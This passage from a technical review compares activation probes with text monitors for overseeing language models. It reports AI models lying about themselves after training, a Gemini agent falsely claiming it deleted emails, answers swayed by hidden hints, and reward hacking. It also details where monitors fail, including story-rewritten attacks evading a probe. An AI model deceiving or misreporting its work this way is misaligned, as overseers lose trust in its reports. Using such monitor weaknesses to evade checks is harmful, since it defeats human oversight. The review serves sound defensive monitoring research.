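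On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the text monitor matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA, all three started much less accurate and improved gradually. The researchers call reasoning performative when the model already strongly favours an answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out.

To measure this, they compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the text monitor's accuracy rise along the reasoning chain. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.95 over the whole chain and the monitor's rises from 0.30 to 0.90, the probe gains 0.10 and the monitor gains 0.60, a difference of 0.50.

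| Model and questions | Probe compared with text monitor | Forced answers compared with text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means the two accuracies rise at the same rate, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead throughout would also score zero. The contrast between easy and hard questions is also much weaker in GPT-OSS than in R1. The researchers trained the probes only on MMLU and applied them to GPQA unchanged, so the probes could have missed an early answer. But forced answering needs no training, and it gave almost the same result for R1.

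The size of the gap also depends on the monitor's instructions, which were not to solve the question itself. A strong language model could often predict R1's answer to an easy question by answering it. So the MMLU result shows that R1 doesn't commit to an answer early in its text, but a reader might still be able to guess the answer.

Much of the later text seems unnecessary for the answer. When the researchers took the probe's prediction as soon as it was 95% confident, they kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens.

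Signs of doubt in the text were more informative. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. In those chains, about 2% of R1's steps contained backtracking, reconsideration or a stated realisation, compared with 4.5% in the other chains. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference. But these steps didn't reliably come just before or just after a shift in the probe's prediction, so a monitor can't use them to locate a change of answer.

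The gap between probes and text monitors also seems to grow with model size. Average probe accuracy on MMLU was 55% for DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, 64% for the 7B, 72% for the 14B and 73% for the 32B, compared with 88% for R1. In the 1.5B model, probe accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the chain of thought. A small model may have to work out answers that a large one can recall, which would fit the difference between MMLU and GPQA.

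But the models differ in more than size. The distilled models don't all come from the same kind of base model, and only R1 went through reinforcement learning. The probes failed at most layers of the 14B model, possibly because probe training was unstable, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Hints that change the answer without appearing in the text

A hidden influence on a model's exam answer could be a safety problem, though a probe's ability to predict the answer early isn't one in itself. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for such influences with a version of the hint test. They used Qwen3-8B with its chain of thought switched on and two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B.

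For every question, the researchers planted a hint pointing to each answer option in turn. When the model chose the hinted option, they called the answer "motivated" if the model had chosen a different option without the hint, and "aligned" if it had chosen the same one. Some hints quoted an expert and others appeared in metadata. For both types, they excluded responses whose reasoning contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata".

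The monitors then had to tell motivated answers from aligned ones. GPT-5-nano read the whole prompt, the reasoning and the answer, while a non-linear probe used a single activation from the last layer. At the end of the reasoning, the probe clearly beat GPT-5-nano on Qwen and Gemma, and by a smaller margin on Llama. A probe applied before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano with the full text.

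In a harder version of the task, the probe also had to rule out cases where the model would resist the hint. The probe's AUC before the reasoning began was between 0.65 and 0.82. That is too low to use the probe as the only monitor, but it could help select responses for closer checking.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint favoured. For Qwen on MMLU with an expert's hint, accuracy at layer 20 was 99% at the start of the chain, fell in the middle to near the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% at the end. Accuracy at the end was high even when the model hadn't followed the hint, so the probe wasn't just reading the model's answer.

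It is less clear what the probe for motivated answers detects. If a model answers most questions correctly without a hint, a hint that changes its answer will usually make the answer wrong, while an answer that already agreed with the hint will usually be right. The probe could therefore do well just by detecting wrong answers, which is often possible from activations.

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues ran into this problem while designing a similar test. When their hints could point to wrong answers, text monitors reached an AUC above 0.96, because they could often succeed just by checking whether the answer was right. A stronger text monitor than GPT-5-nano might therefore have matched the probe. Excluding responses that mention the hint also removed the cases easiest for a text monitor.

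### Predicting harmful responses

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) predicted whether seven reasoning models would give harmful responses, using only what came before the response. This is closer to what a deployed monitor has to do. In 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, either the reasoning or the response was harmful but not both.

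Some of these mismatches are mild. In one, a user asked for prank call ideas. The model stressed in its reasoning that the ideas should be harmless, then suggested pretending to be a stranded hiker. WildGuard, the classifier that supplied the labels, rated the reasoning safe and the response harmful. The 3% to 12% therefore includes borderline judgements as well as cases where the reasoning looked safe but the response was seriously harmful.

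Their probe combined small neural networks at 12 to 14 layers. It summarised many tokens by keeping the highest value in each coordinate, a method called max pooling. For example, two tokens with the values (0.2, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.1) become (0.5, 0.9). The table compares the probe's AUC with that of the best of three language models that read the reasoning.

| Reasoning model | Best text judge | Probe on the last token | Probe with max pooling |
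|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.852 | 0.833 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.863 | 0.887 | 0.968 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.833 | 0.871 | 0.957 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.848 | 0.934 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.750 | 0.837 | 0.963 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.791 | 0.712 | 0.934 |

The pooled probe performed best on every model, but it had more information than the judges. It used activations from the user's prompt as well as the reasoning, and the prompt alone often shows whether a request is harmful. The judges were given only the reasoning and a short description of harm. The probe was also trained on responses labelled by WildGuard, which labelled the test responses too.

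WildGuard's labeling patterns can't explain the whole advantage. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the max-pooling probe on existing examples with their original labels, its AUC fell by less than 0.03 on the Llama and Qwen models and by 0.10 to 0.12 on the two Gemma models.

Probes did much worse when the reasoning was misleading. At a false-positive rate of 5%, they caught only about 40% of the cases in which the reasoning didn't match the response. Their high overall AUC therefore comes mostly from cases where the two agree. A developer who added a probe to catch the mismatches that a text monitor misses would still miss more than half of them.

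Chrabąszcz and colleagues tried to improve on this by recording the probe's score after every token and training a second classifier on the shape of that curve, including its final level, slope and variability. They tested 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where the ordinary probe had an AUC below 0.70, the second classifier's AUC was 0.217 higher on average. But its advantage on the mismatched cases was not statistically significant.

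The curve's final level was the most useful feature for predicting harmful responses, and those predictions improved as the classifier received more of the reasoning. For mathematical errors, the curve's variability was most useful, and the first 5% of the reasoning worked nearly as well as all of it.

When the probe read one token at a time, its score changed by an average of 0.26 between neighbouring tokens. A sudden drop such as the refusal cliff is therefore more convincing when averaged over many prompts than in a single chain. The choice of pooling method is also easy to get wrong. In the first version of their paper, Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that average pooling did little better than guessing, but in the revised version its average AUC is 0.913, just below max pooling's 0.925.

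### When counting words works as well

None of these comparisons includes a text classifier trained on the same examples as the probe. Ivanova and colleagues included one in their comparison on nine tasks about chains of thought. Their classifier is a logistic regression on word counts, with more weight given to words that appear in few texts. They compared it with several kinds of probe and with GPT-5.2, given instructions either alone or with a few examples. If the classifier performs as well as a probe, the text must contain a usable signal, even if GPT-5.2 misses it.

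In one task, the monitor had to predict whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The right answer was yes in half the cases, but when GPT-5.2 had to give a plain yes or no, it answered yes in 97% to 100% of all cases. The probes had AUCs above 0.90 on mathematical puzzles, even when trained only on other subjects. Predictions based on word counts were also far better than GPT-5.2's, so the text contained useful information that GPT-5.2 failed to use. The test had only 58 cases, and a better prompt might have helped GPT-5.2.

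In another task, hints supposedly from a Stanford professor always pointed to the correct answer, so a monitor couldn't succeed by checking the answer. On questions similar to the training data, GPT-5.2 had a g-mean² of 0.77, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for the probes and 0.65 for word counts. On questions about everyday physical tasks, the attention probe scored 0.67, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5.2 with instructions alone and 0.40 for word counts. A developer who tested only one set of questions would therefore have chosen the wrong monitor for the other.

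In a third task, a user stated an opinion about a moral dilemma, and the monitor had to tell whether Qwen agreed because of that opinion. A linear probe scored 0.81 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.83. When Ivanova and colleagues replaced the dilemmas with questions about sarcasm, both scores fell to about chance, and a monitor based on word counts lost the least. AUC fell less than these scores did, so much of the loss came from thresholds that did not suit the new questions.

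In the sarcasm test, a simple measure of how undecided Qwen was during its reasoning reached an AUC of 0.83, so it is hard to tell whether a successful monitor has detected deference to the user or just uncertainty.

Results on the remaining tasks were also mixed. GPT-5.2 did better than most other methods at recognising unusually long reasoning chains. On a new kind of question, no method did much better than chance at predicting how confident Qwen would later say it was. Overall, the best probe or word-based method beat the best GPT-5.2 monitor on six of the nine tasks.

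That count doesn't show how often probes would outperform text monitors in practice, because Ivanova and colleagues looked for tasks on which GPT-5.2 falls short. They say it already does well on most realistic tasks. Each task also used chains from only one model.

A simple text search is sometimes enough to catch cheating, without a probe or a language model. In the small reward-hacking experiment mentioned earlier, it worked as well as a probe. The probe did little better than guessing before the model began to write, when an early warning would have been most useful.

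When the grader also required several lines of working, the model reasoned honestly instead of learning to fake them, so the experiment never produced the hidden cheating that would justify a probe. This result may not apply to larger models, which have learned shortcuts that they rarely mention, such as the lookup tables described earlier.

### Lies on instruction and lies from training

Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute found in *Did you lie?* (2026) that a text judge can also beat probes. They first told 31 open-weight models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about facts the models knew. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

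They then trained 13 reasoning models to lie about themselves. One assumed the user was a woman and chose French word endings to match, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. All 13 came from two similar 27-billion-parameter Qwen models.

One probe read the model's visible answer, and another read its yes-or-no reply when asked whether it had lied. A third detector used the probabilities of the model's replies to 50 unrelated questions. The researchers trained all three afresh for each model rather than reusing old ones. The table shows medians for instructed and trained lies. The instructed lies come from the corresponding untrained Qwen models.

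| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, instructed lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes had the same AUC on trained lies but different balanced accuracy, so a poor threshold made the probe on the answer much less useful. The researchers had set that threshold using ordinary requests.

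The fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro, read both the reasoning and the answer and had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases in which the reasoning showed that the model believed the opposite of its answer, which favored any monitor that could read the reasoning. The probe on the answer ignored the reasoning tokens. The result shows that a text judge works well when the reasoning openly contradicts the answer, but it provides little evidence about models that also hide their beliefs in their reasoning.

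The probe on the answer and the unrelated-questions method also did poorly when the researchers only instructed ordinary models to hide the user's gender, so training wasn't the only reason they failed. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on those models. Its decline on the trained models is therefore better evidence that fine-tuning made lies harder to detect.

Cooney and colleagues don't establish whether lies are easier to detect in reasoning models than in others. They related detection to general capability, which reasoning training usually raises, so their trend can't separate the effect of reasoning training from that of capability. All the models they trained to lie were reasoning models, so there were no ordinary chat models to compare them with. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that probes for deception may also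 miss a model that believes its harmful conduct is right, because such a model has no internal conflict to detect.

### Whether reasoning training caused the gap

Most of these experiments studied models only after training, so they can show a gap between a model's activations and its text, but not whether reasoning training caused it.

On the recall questions in *Reasoning Theater*, reasoning training may have changed the text more than the activations. The probe could predict many of R1's answers while R1 was still processing the question. If R1's base model already favoured the same answers at that point, then training mainly added a long passage before the answer. The probe's lead over the text would then come from that delay, with no change in how easily a probe could read the answer. An ordinary chat model that answered at once would leave a probe almost no time to predict the answer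 before it appeared in the text.

Comparisons between finished models don't settle the question either. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment, the probe had a large advantage over the text monitor on Qwen, the only reasoning model, and also on Gemma, a chat model. Its advantage was smaller on Llama, another chat model. The three models differ in family and size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

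A direct test could use a sequence of checkpoints such as Olmo 3's. At each checkpoint, researchers would train a new probe and a text classifier on the same number of examples and see whether the probe's lead over the classifier grew. As in any comparison of newly trained probes, they would also need to run each checkpoint on text generated by the other checkpoints.

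## Choosing which version of a model to monitor

An operator who replaces a chat model with a reasoning model has at least four ways to keep monitoring activations. The operator can train a new probe on the reasoning model, reuse a probe trained on an earlier version, use a probe built on a description of activations that different models share, or have another model read the transcript and probe that model's activations. None of the studies below compares all four on the same task, so their scores can't be used to rank the options. The options also differ in how much access, labeling and money they require.

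| Choice | What the operator must see | Labelled examples for the new model | Extra computing per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh probe | Activations | For training and testing | Almost none |
| Base-trained probe, carried forward | Activations of the same length as before | For testing only | Almost none |
| Probe on a shared description | Activations at every layer | For testing only | A comparison with a few hundred stored examples |
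| Probe on a second model | The transcript | For testing only, once the probe exists | A full pass of the second model over the transcript |

### A fresh probe on the deployed model

On the distilled models that Tsatsos tested, fresh probes ranked prompts slightly better than transferred ones. Fresh probes also tend to do better after post-training than before it. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), a truth probe had a lower error on two post-trained versions of Olmo 3 (7B Instruct and 32B Think) than on the base model at every number of training labels.

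Most of the improvement in probe accuracy may come from supervised training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes fresh probes for information that a model had to track in its context. On OLMo 2 7B, their accuracy rose from 0.787 on the base model to 0.953 after supervised training, then levelled off during preference tuning and RLVR. In a separate run of 2,400 reinforcement learning steps on code, starting from Olmo 3's base model, refitted probes showed no trend in accuracy, although the model's own recall fell from 59% to 51%. A fresh probe can therefore stay accurate while the model gets worse at using the same information.

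The work needed to retrain a probe for a new model depends on what the probe detects. If it detects harmful prompts, the old labels still apply, because a prompt is just as harmful whichever model processes it. The operator only has to run the old training prompts through the new model and refit the probe. If the probe detects something the model does, such as lying or complying with a harmful request, the old labels are of little use because the new model will respond differently. Someone has to collect and label the new responses.

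### A base-trained probe carried forward

*The base case*, an anonymous conference submission from October 2026 that Shire and Kim summarise, tests whether it is better to train a probe on the base model or on a later version. It trains probes on the base model and the post-training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, then applies each probe unchanged to the other checkpoints and to fine-tuned versions of the final model. The probes trained on the base model withstood later training best.

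However, new probes trained on later checkpoints separated the classes better than the base model's probe did on the base model. The base-trained probe is therefore the most durable choice, but it may not be the most accurate for a particular release. It suits an operator who expects many updates and can't refit after each one.

The rankings held in this study, but a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate no longer produced that rate. A shift shared by all the scores would explain both results, as in the earlier examples. Real updates also stretch or compress the scores, but the shared shift seems to be the larger effect. When Shire and Kim recalculated the mean and spread they used to rescale activations, correcting the mean alone accounted for about 76% of the improvement.

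Updates to an already post-trained model moved the threshold less than updates to the base model. An operator could therefore train the probe on the base model but set its threshold on the first post-trained version, which would leave less drift to correct later.

Correcting the drift requires the right reference data. *The base case* reports that resetting the threshold on benign inputs restored the false-alarm rate only when those inputs came from the same population as the original validation inputs. Recalculating the rescaling is riskier. Shire and Kim trained their probes on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, so a rescaled activation of zero lay midway between the classes. If the operator recalculates the mean from ordinary traffic, which is almost all benign, zero moves to the middle of the benign prompts and their scores rise. Recalculating from traffic that was 1% harmful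 produced 5 to 24 times the intended number of false alarms, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 times for a balanced set.

### Describing activations by their angles to anchors

A plain probe trained on one model can't be used on another whose activations have a different length, so Shire and Kim had to leave out the update from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. Even when the lengths match, the same coordinate may represent different things in two independently trained models.

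Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get around this by describing each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of anchor examples. Every model processes the same anchors, 300 or 600 of them in the main experiments. For a new example *x*, the *i*-th coordinate is its angle to anchor *aᵢ*:

*rᵢ*(*x*) = arccos( *g*(*x*) · *g*(*aᵢ*) / (‖*g*(*x*)‖ ‖*g*(*aᵢ*)‖) )

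Here *g*(*x*) joins the activations from all layers into one vector, which removes the need to match one model's layers to another's.

Suppose each activation in one model has two numbers, the two anchors are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an example is at (4, 3). The angles between the example and the anchors are 36.9° and 53.1°. In a second model, each activation has three numbers, the anchors are at (0, 0, 2) and (0, 5, 0), and the same example is at (0, 3, 4). The angles are the same as in the first model, so a probe that takes these two angles as its input gives the example the same score in both models.

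Bakker and Louizos trained probes on some models and applied them unchanged to others. They chose which probe to transfer by how well it worked on the other source models. Applying it to a new model requires only running that model once on the anchors, without labels. In the safety tests, the probe had to predict whether a separate safety classifier would judge the model's response unsafe.

| Task | Ordinary probe, same model (AUC) | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, carried from another model |
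|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe responses, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct solutions, MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

The researchers report that transfer preserved at least 85% of performance above chance on average for each kind of task. For BeaverTails alone, the figure is (0.864 − 0.5) / (0.949 − 0.5), or 81%. Ordinary probes did no better than guessing when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same length, so the successful transfer depended on the anchors.

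Transfer to unfamiliar model families was much less reliable. On the two safety datasets, AUC was 0.79 and 0.88 for OLMo-3-7B, 0.63 and 0.73 for Gemma-3-12B, and 0.58 and 0.67 for GPT-OSS-20B. The BeaverTails figures are uncertain because these newer models gave unsafe responses only 1% to 5% of the time. On mathematics, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B scored about 0.785 on that model, but the transferred probe scored 0.52, so it missed information that was present in the model's internal states.

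This failure is especially relevant here because GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model and the source models were not. The probe read the first 128 tokens of each solution, by which point a chat model may be well into its working but a reasoning model may have barely begun. GPT-OSS-20B also differs from the source models in using only some of its parameters for each token, and Bakker and Louizos can't say which difference caused the failure.

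Losses were also larger when they measured detection at a 10% false-alarm rate instead of AUC. For a distilled model built from the same base, an ordinary transferred probe already works fairly well, so anchors may add little. But when Bakker and Louizos lightly fine-tuned Qwen models on refusals, anchored probes for harmful prompts held up better than ordinary ones. Anchors are most useful when the operator switches to a model with activations of a different length.

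### Probing a second model that rereads the transcript

Operators often have no access to a commercial model's activations, but they can feed its transcripts to an open-weight model and probe that model's activations instead. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tried this on AI agents that carry out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox, in simulated apps. Some agents misreported what they had done. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread.

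A judge model compared each agent's reports with the execution record and labelled false claims as falsification. The researchers then replayed transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained a linear probe on its layer-27 activations. They used the probe to score every token the agent had written and took the highest score as the transcript's score.

| Gemini transcripts | Deceptive / other | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | At 2% | At 5% |
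|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 / 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Falsification, concealment or evasion | 39 / 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The probe had an AUC of 0.979 but caught only 7 of the 37 false reports at a 1% false-alarm rate. At a 2% false-alarm rate it caught 21, or 57%, though with so few cases the 95% interval for that percentage runs from about 41% to 71%.

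The false-alarm rates are also less strict than they appear. Zhang, Yan and colleagues set them per neutral turn but counted detections per transcript, and the agents' transcripts averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 2% rate per turn would flag about 28% of honest 16-turn transcripts (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The true figure could be much lower if false alarms cluster in a few transcripts.

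This method is well suited to detecting falsification because the transcript contains the evidence, such as a tool returning an error and the agent then reporting success. The earlier experiment in which a Qwen chat model read other models' reasoning also suggests that much of what a probe detects can be recovered from the text alone.

But a second model can't recover what only the first model computed. Suppose two agents write the same transcript, one because it is mistaken and the other because its developers trained it to lie. GLM's activations will be identical when it reads either one, since they depend only on GLM's weights and the text. No probe on GLM could tell the agents apart, however much training data it had, though a probe on each agent's own activations might. The problem gets worse if the provider hides the chain of thought or supplies only a summary, because the second model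 then has less to read.

The second model's weights stay fixed when the operator changes agents, so its probe doesn't need retraining for new weights. Its threshold can still fail on a reasoning model's transcripts, which are longer and use different wording. The AgentDecept results come from Gemini transcripts, and Gemini 3.8 Flash also wrote the synthetic dialogues that supplemented the training data, so the results don't show how well the probe would work on another developer's agent.

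### Long inputs and two-stage monitors

Google and Anthropic have both studied probes as misuse filters that use little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google's researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with whole code repositories, often close to a million tokens long.

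| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Selected probe: attention within short windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% |

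Averaging fails because the harmless text is so much longer than the request. If 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt score +10 and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The selected probe calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which would be +10 here.

Keeping the highest score creates the opposite problem, because a longer prompt has more chances to trigger a false alarm. A prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000 separate ten-token windows. If each window had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm, 59% of harmless prompts that long would trigger at least one. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

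The selected probe performed well enough to inform the monitors that Google deployed, but it was not robust to evasion. It missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text monitor, missed 21%.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic reused the activations of a model in the Claude 3 Sonnet family to detect prompts seeking help with biological weapons. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. A probe with a moving average did about as well as a separate classifier that costs 2% as much to run as the main model. Retraining only the main model's last layer as a classifier did slightly better than a separate classifier that costs 25% as much. Like a probe, the retrained layer depends on the main model's activations, so it can become less accurate after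 that model is updated.

Both studies also used the probe to decide which prompts a more expensive monitor should check. If *f* is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on, the average cost of a harmless prompt is

total cost = cost of first stage + *f* × cost of second stage

If a probe uses 0.1% of the compute of a main-model pass and sends 5% of prompts to a monitor that uses as much compute as the main model, monitoring adds an average of 5.1% to the compute for each prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that a two-stage system could cut monitoring compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Google's version uses the probe alone to flag or clear prompts when its score is clear, and sends only uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had a lower error than Flash alone with about a fiftieth of the compute, though the error bars are wide.

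Cunningham and colleagues didn't test their probes against attackers specifically trying to fool them. The costs they report are illustrative because the real ones are confidential. Both studies monitored prompts only. For a monitor of a reasoning model, the length problem recurs in the chain of thought, even when the user's prompt is short.

### Replacing a chat model with its reasoning distillation

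Suppose an operator runs Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with a linear probe for harmful prompts, then replaces the model with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek trained from that chat model. The activation vectors have the same length in both models, so the old probe still runs. The operator has 2,000 stored benign prompts and 400 labelled harmful ones that were not used to train the probe. The scores in this example are invented.

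The operator first puts the benign prompts into the new model's format and scores them. The old threshold flagged 10 of the first 1,000 before the update and flags 60 now, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 6%. Checking AUC instead would probably have missed this change. In Shire and Kim's 156 tests of individual layers, counting alarms on stored prompts caught 94% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, while checking AUC caught 2%. Counting also raised a needless warning in 11% of the other cases.

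Next, the operator moves the threshold to the tenth-highest of those 1,000 scores and checks it on the other 1,000 prompts. The new threshold flags 12 of them, well within the range expected by chance if the true rate is 1%. A threshold set on far fewer prompts would be less reliable. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), thresholds set on 100 benign prompts to give a 5% false-alarm rate actually gave rates of 4% to 9%.

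The stored prompts have to be labelled correctly. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so ten mislabelled prompts can determine where it goes. When Shire and Kim put the ten highest-scoring harmful prompts into a set of that size, the reset monitor caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

The stored set should also include harmless prompts that sound dangerous. After an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, Shire and Kim's probe flagged 17% more ordinary benign prompts and more than twice as many of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest. A threshold that works for general traffic could still block a large share of legitimate questions about security or medicine.

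The operator then checks the 400 harmful prompts. The old model's monitor caught 280 of them, or 70%. On the new model, the old threshold catches 340, but only because it flags more prompts of every kind. The reset threshold catches 248, or 62%. If scores follow normal distributions of equal width, this eight-point loss corresponds to a fall in AUC from about 0.978 to 0.969, a change small enough to overlook.

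To find out whether refitting would help, the operator runs the old training prompts through the new model and fits a new probe. If the new probe catches 72% at the same false-alarm rate, the old probe was outdated and the operator should replace it. If the new probe catches only 63%, harm is probably harder for a linear probe to detect in the new model's activations at that layer. The operator could then try other layers or send more prompts to a text monitor.

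The choice of tokens can change these results substantially. When Meta updated Llama-3-8B-Instruct to version 3.1, the false-alarm rate more than doubled for a probe that averaged over the user's message but fell by at least half for one that read the last position of the formatted prompt. Shire and Kim also reselected the layer for the second test, so the position may not explain all the difference. The operator should therefore test the exact combination of format, layer and tokens that the live monitor will use.

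The chain of thought needs its own probe, as the refusal experiments suggested, and a probe that predicts compliance probably works best at the end of the chain. The operator has to let the new model reason about the stored benign prompts and use those chains to set a separate threshold. A compliance probe also needs new labels.

Adding a second monitor can raise the overall false-alarm rate. If the prompt probe and the reasoning probe each have a 1% false-alarm rate, together they could flag up to 2% of harmless conversations. To keep the total within 1%, the operator could set each probe to 0.5%. With scores from 1,000 benign examples, each threshold would then be near the fifth-highest score, which makes it more sensitive to chance. Using 5,000 examples would put it near the 25th-highest score and make it much more stable.

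If the reasoning probe keeps the highest score from any ten-token window, a 2,000-token chain gives it ten times as many chances to raise a false alarm as a 200-token chat reply. The operator should set the threshold using the highest score from each complete benign chain and recheck it if the model starts to write longer chains.
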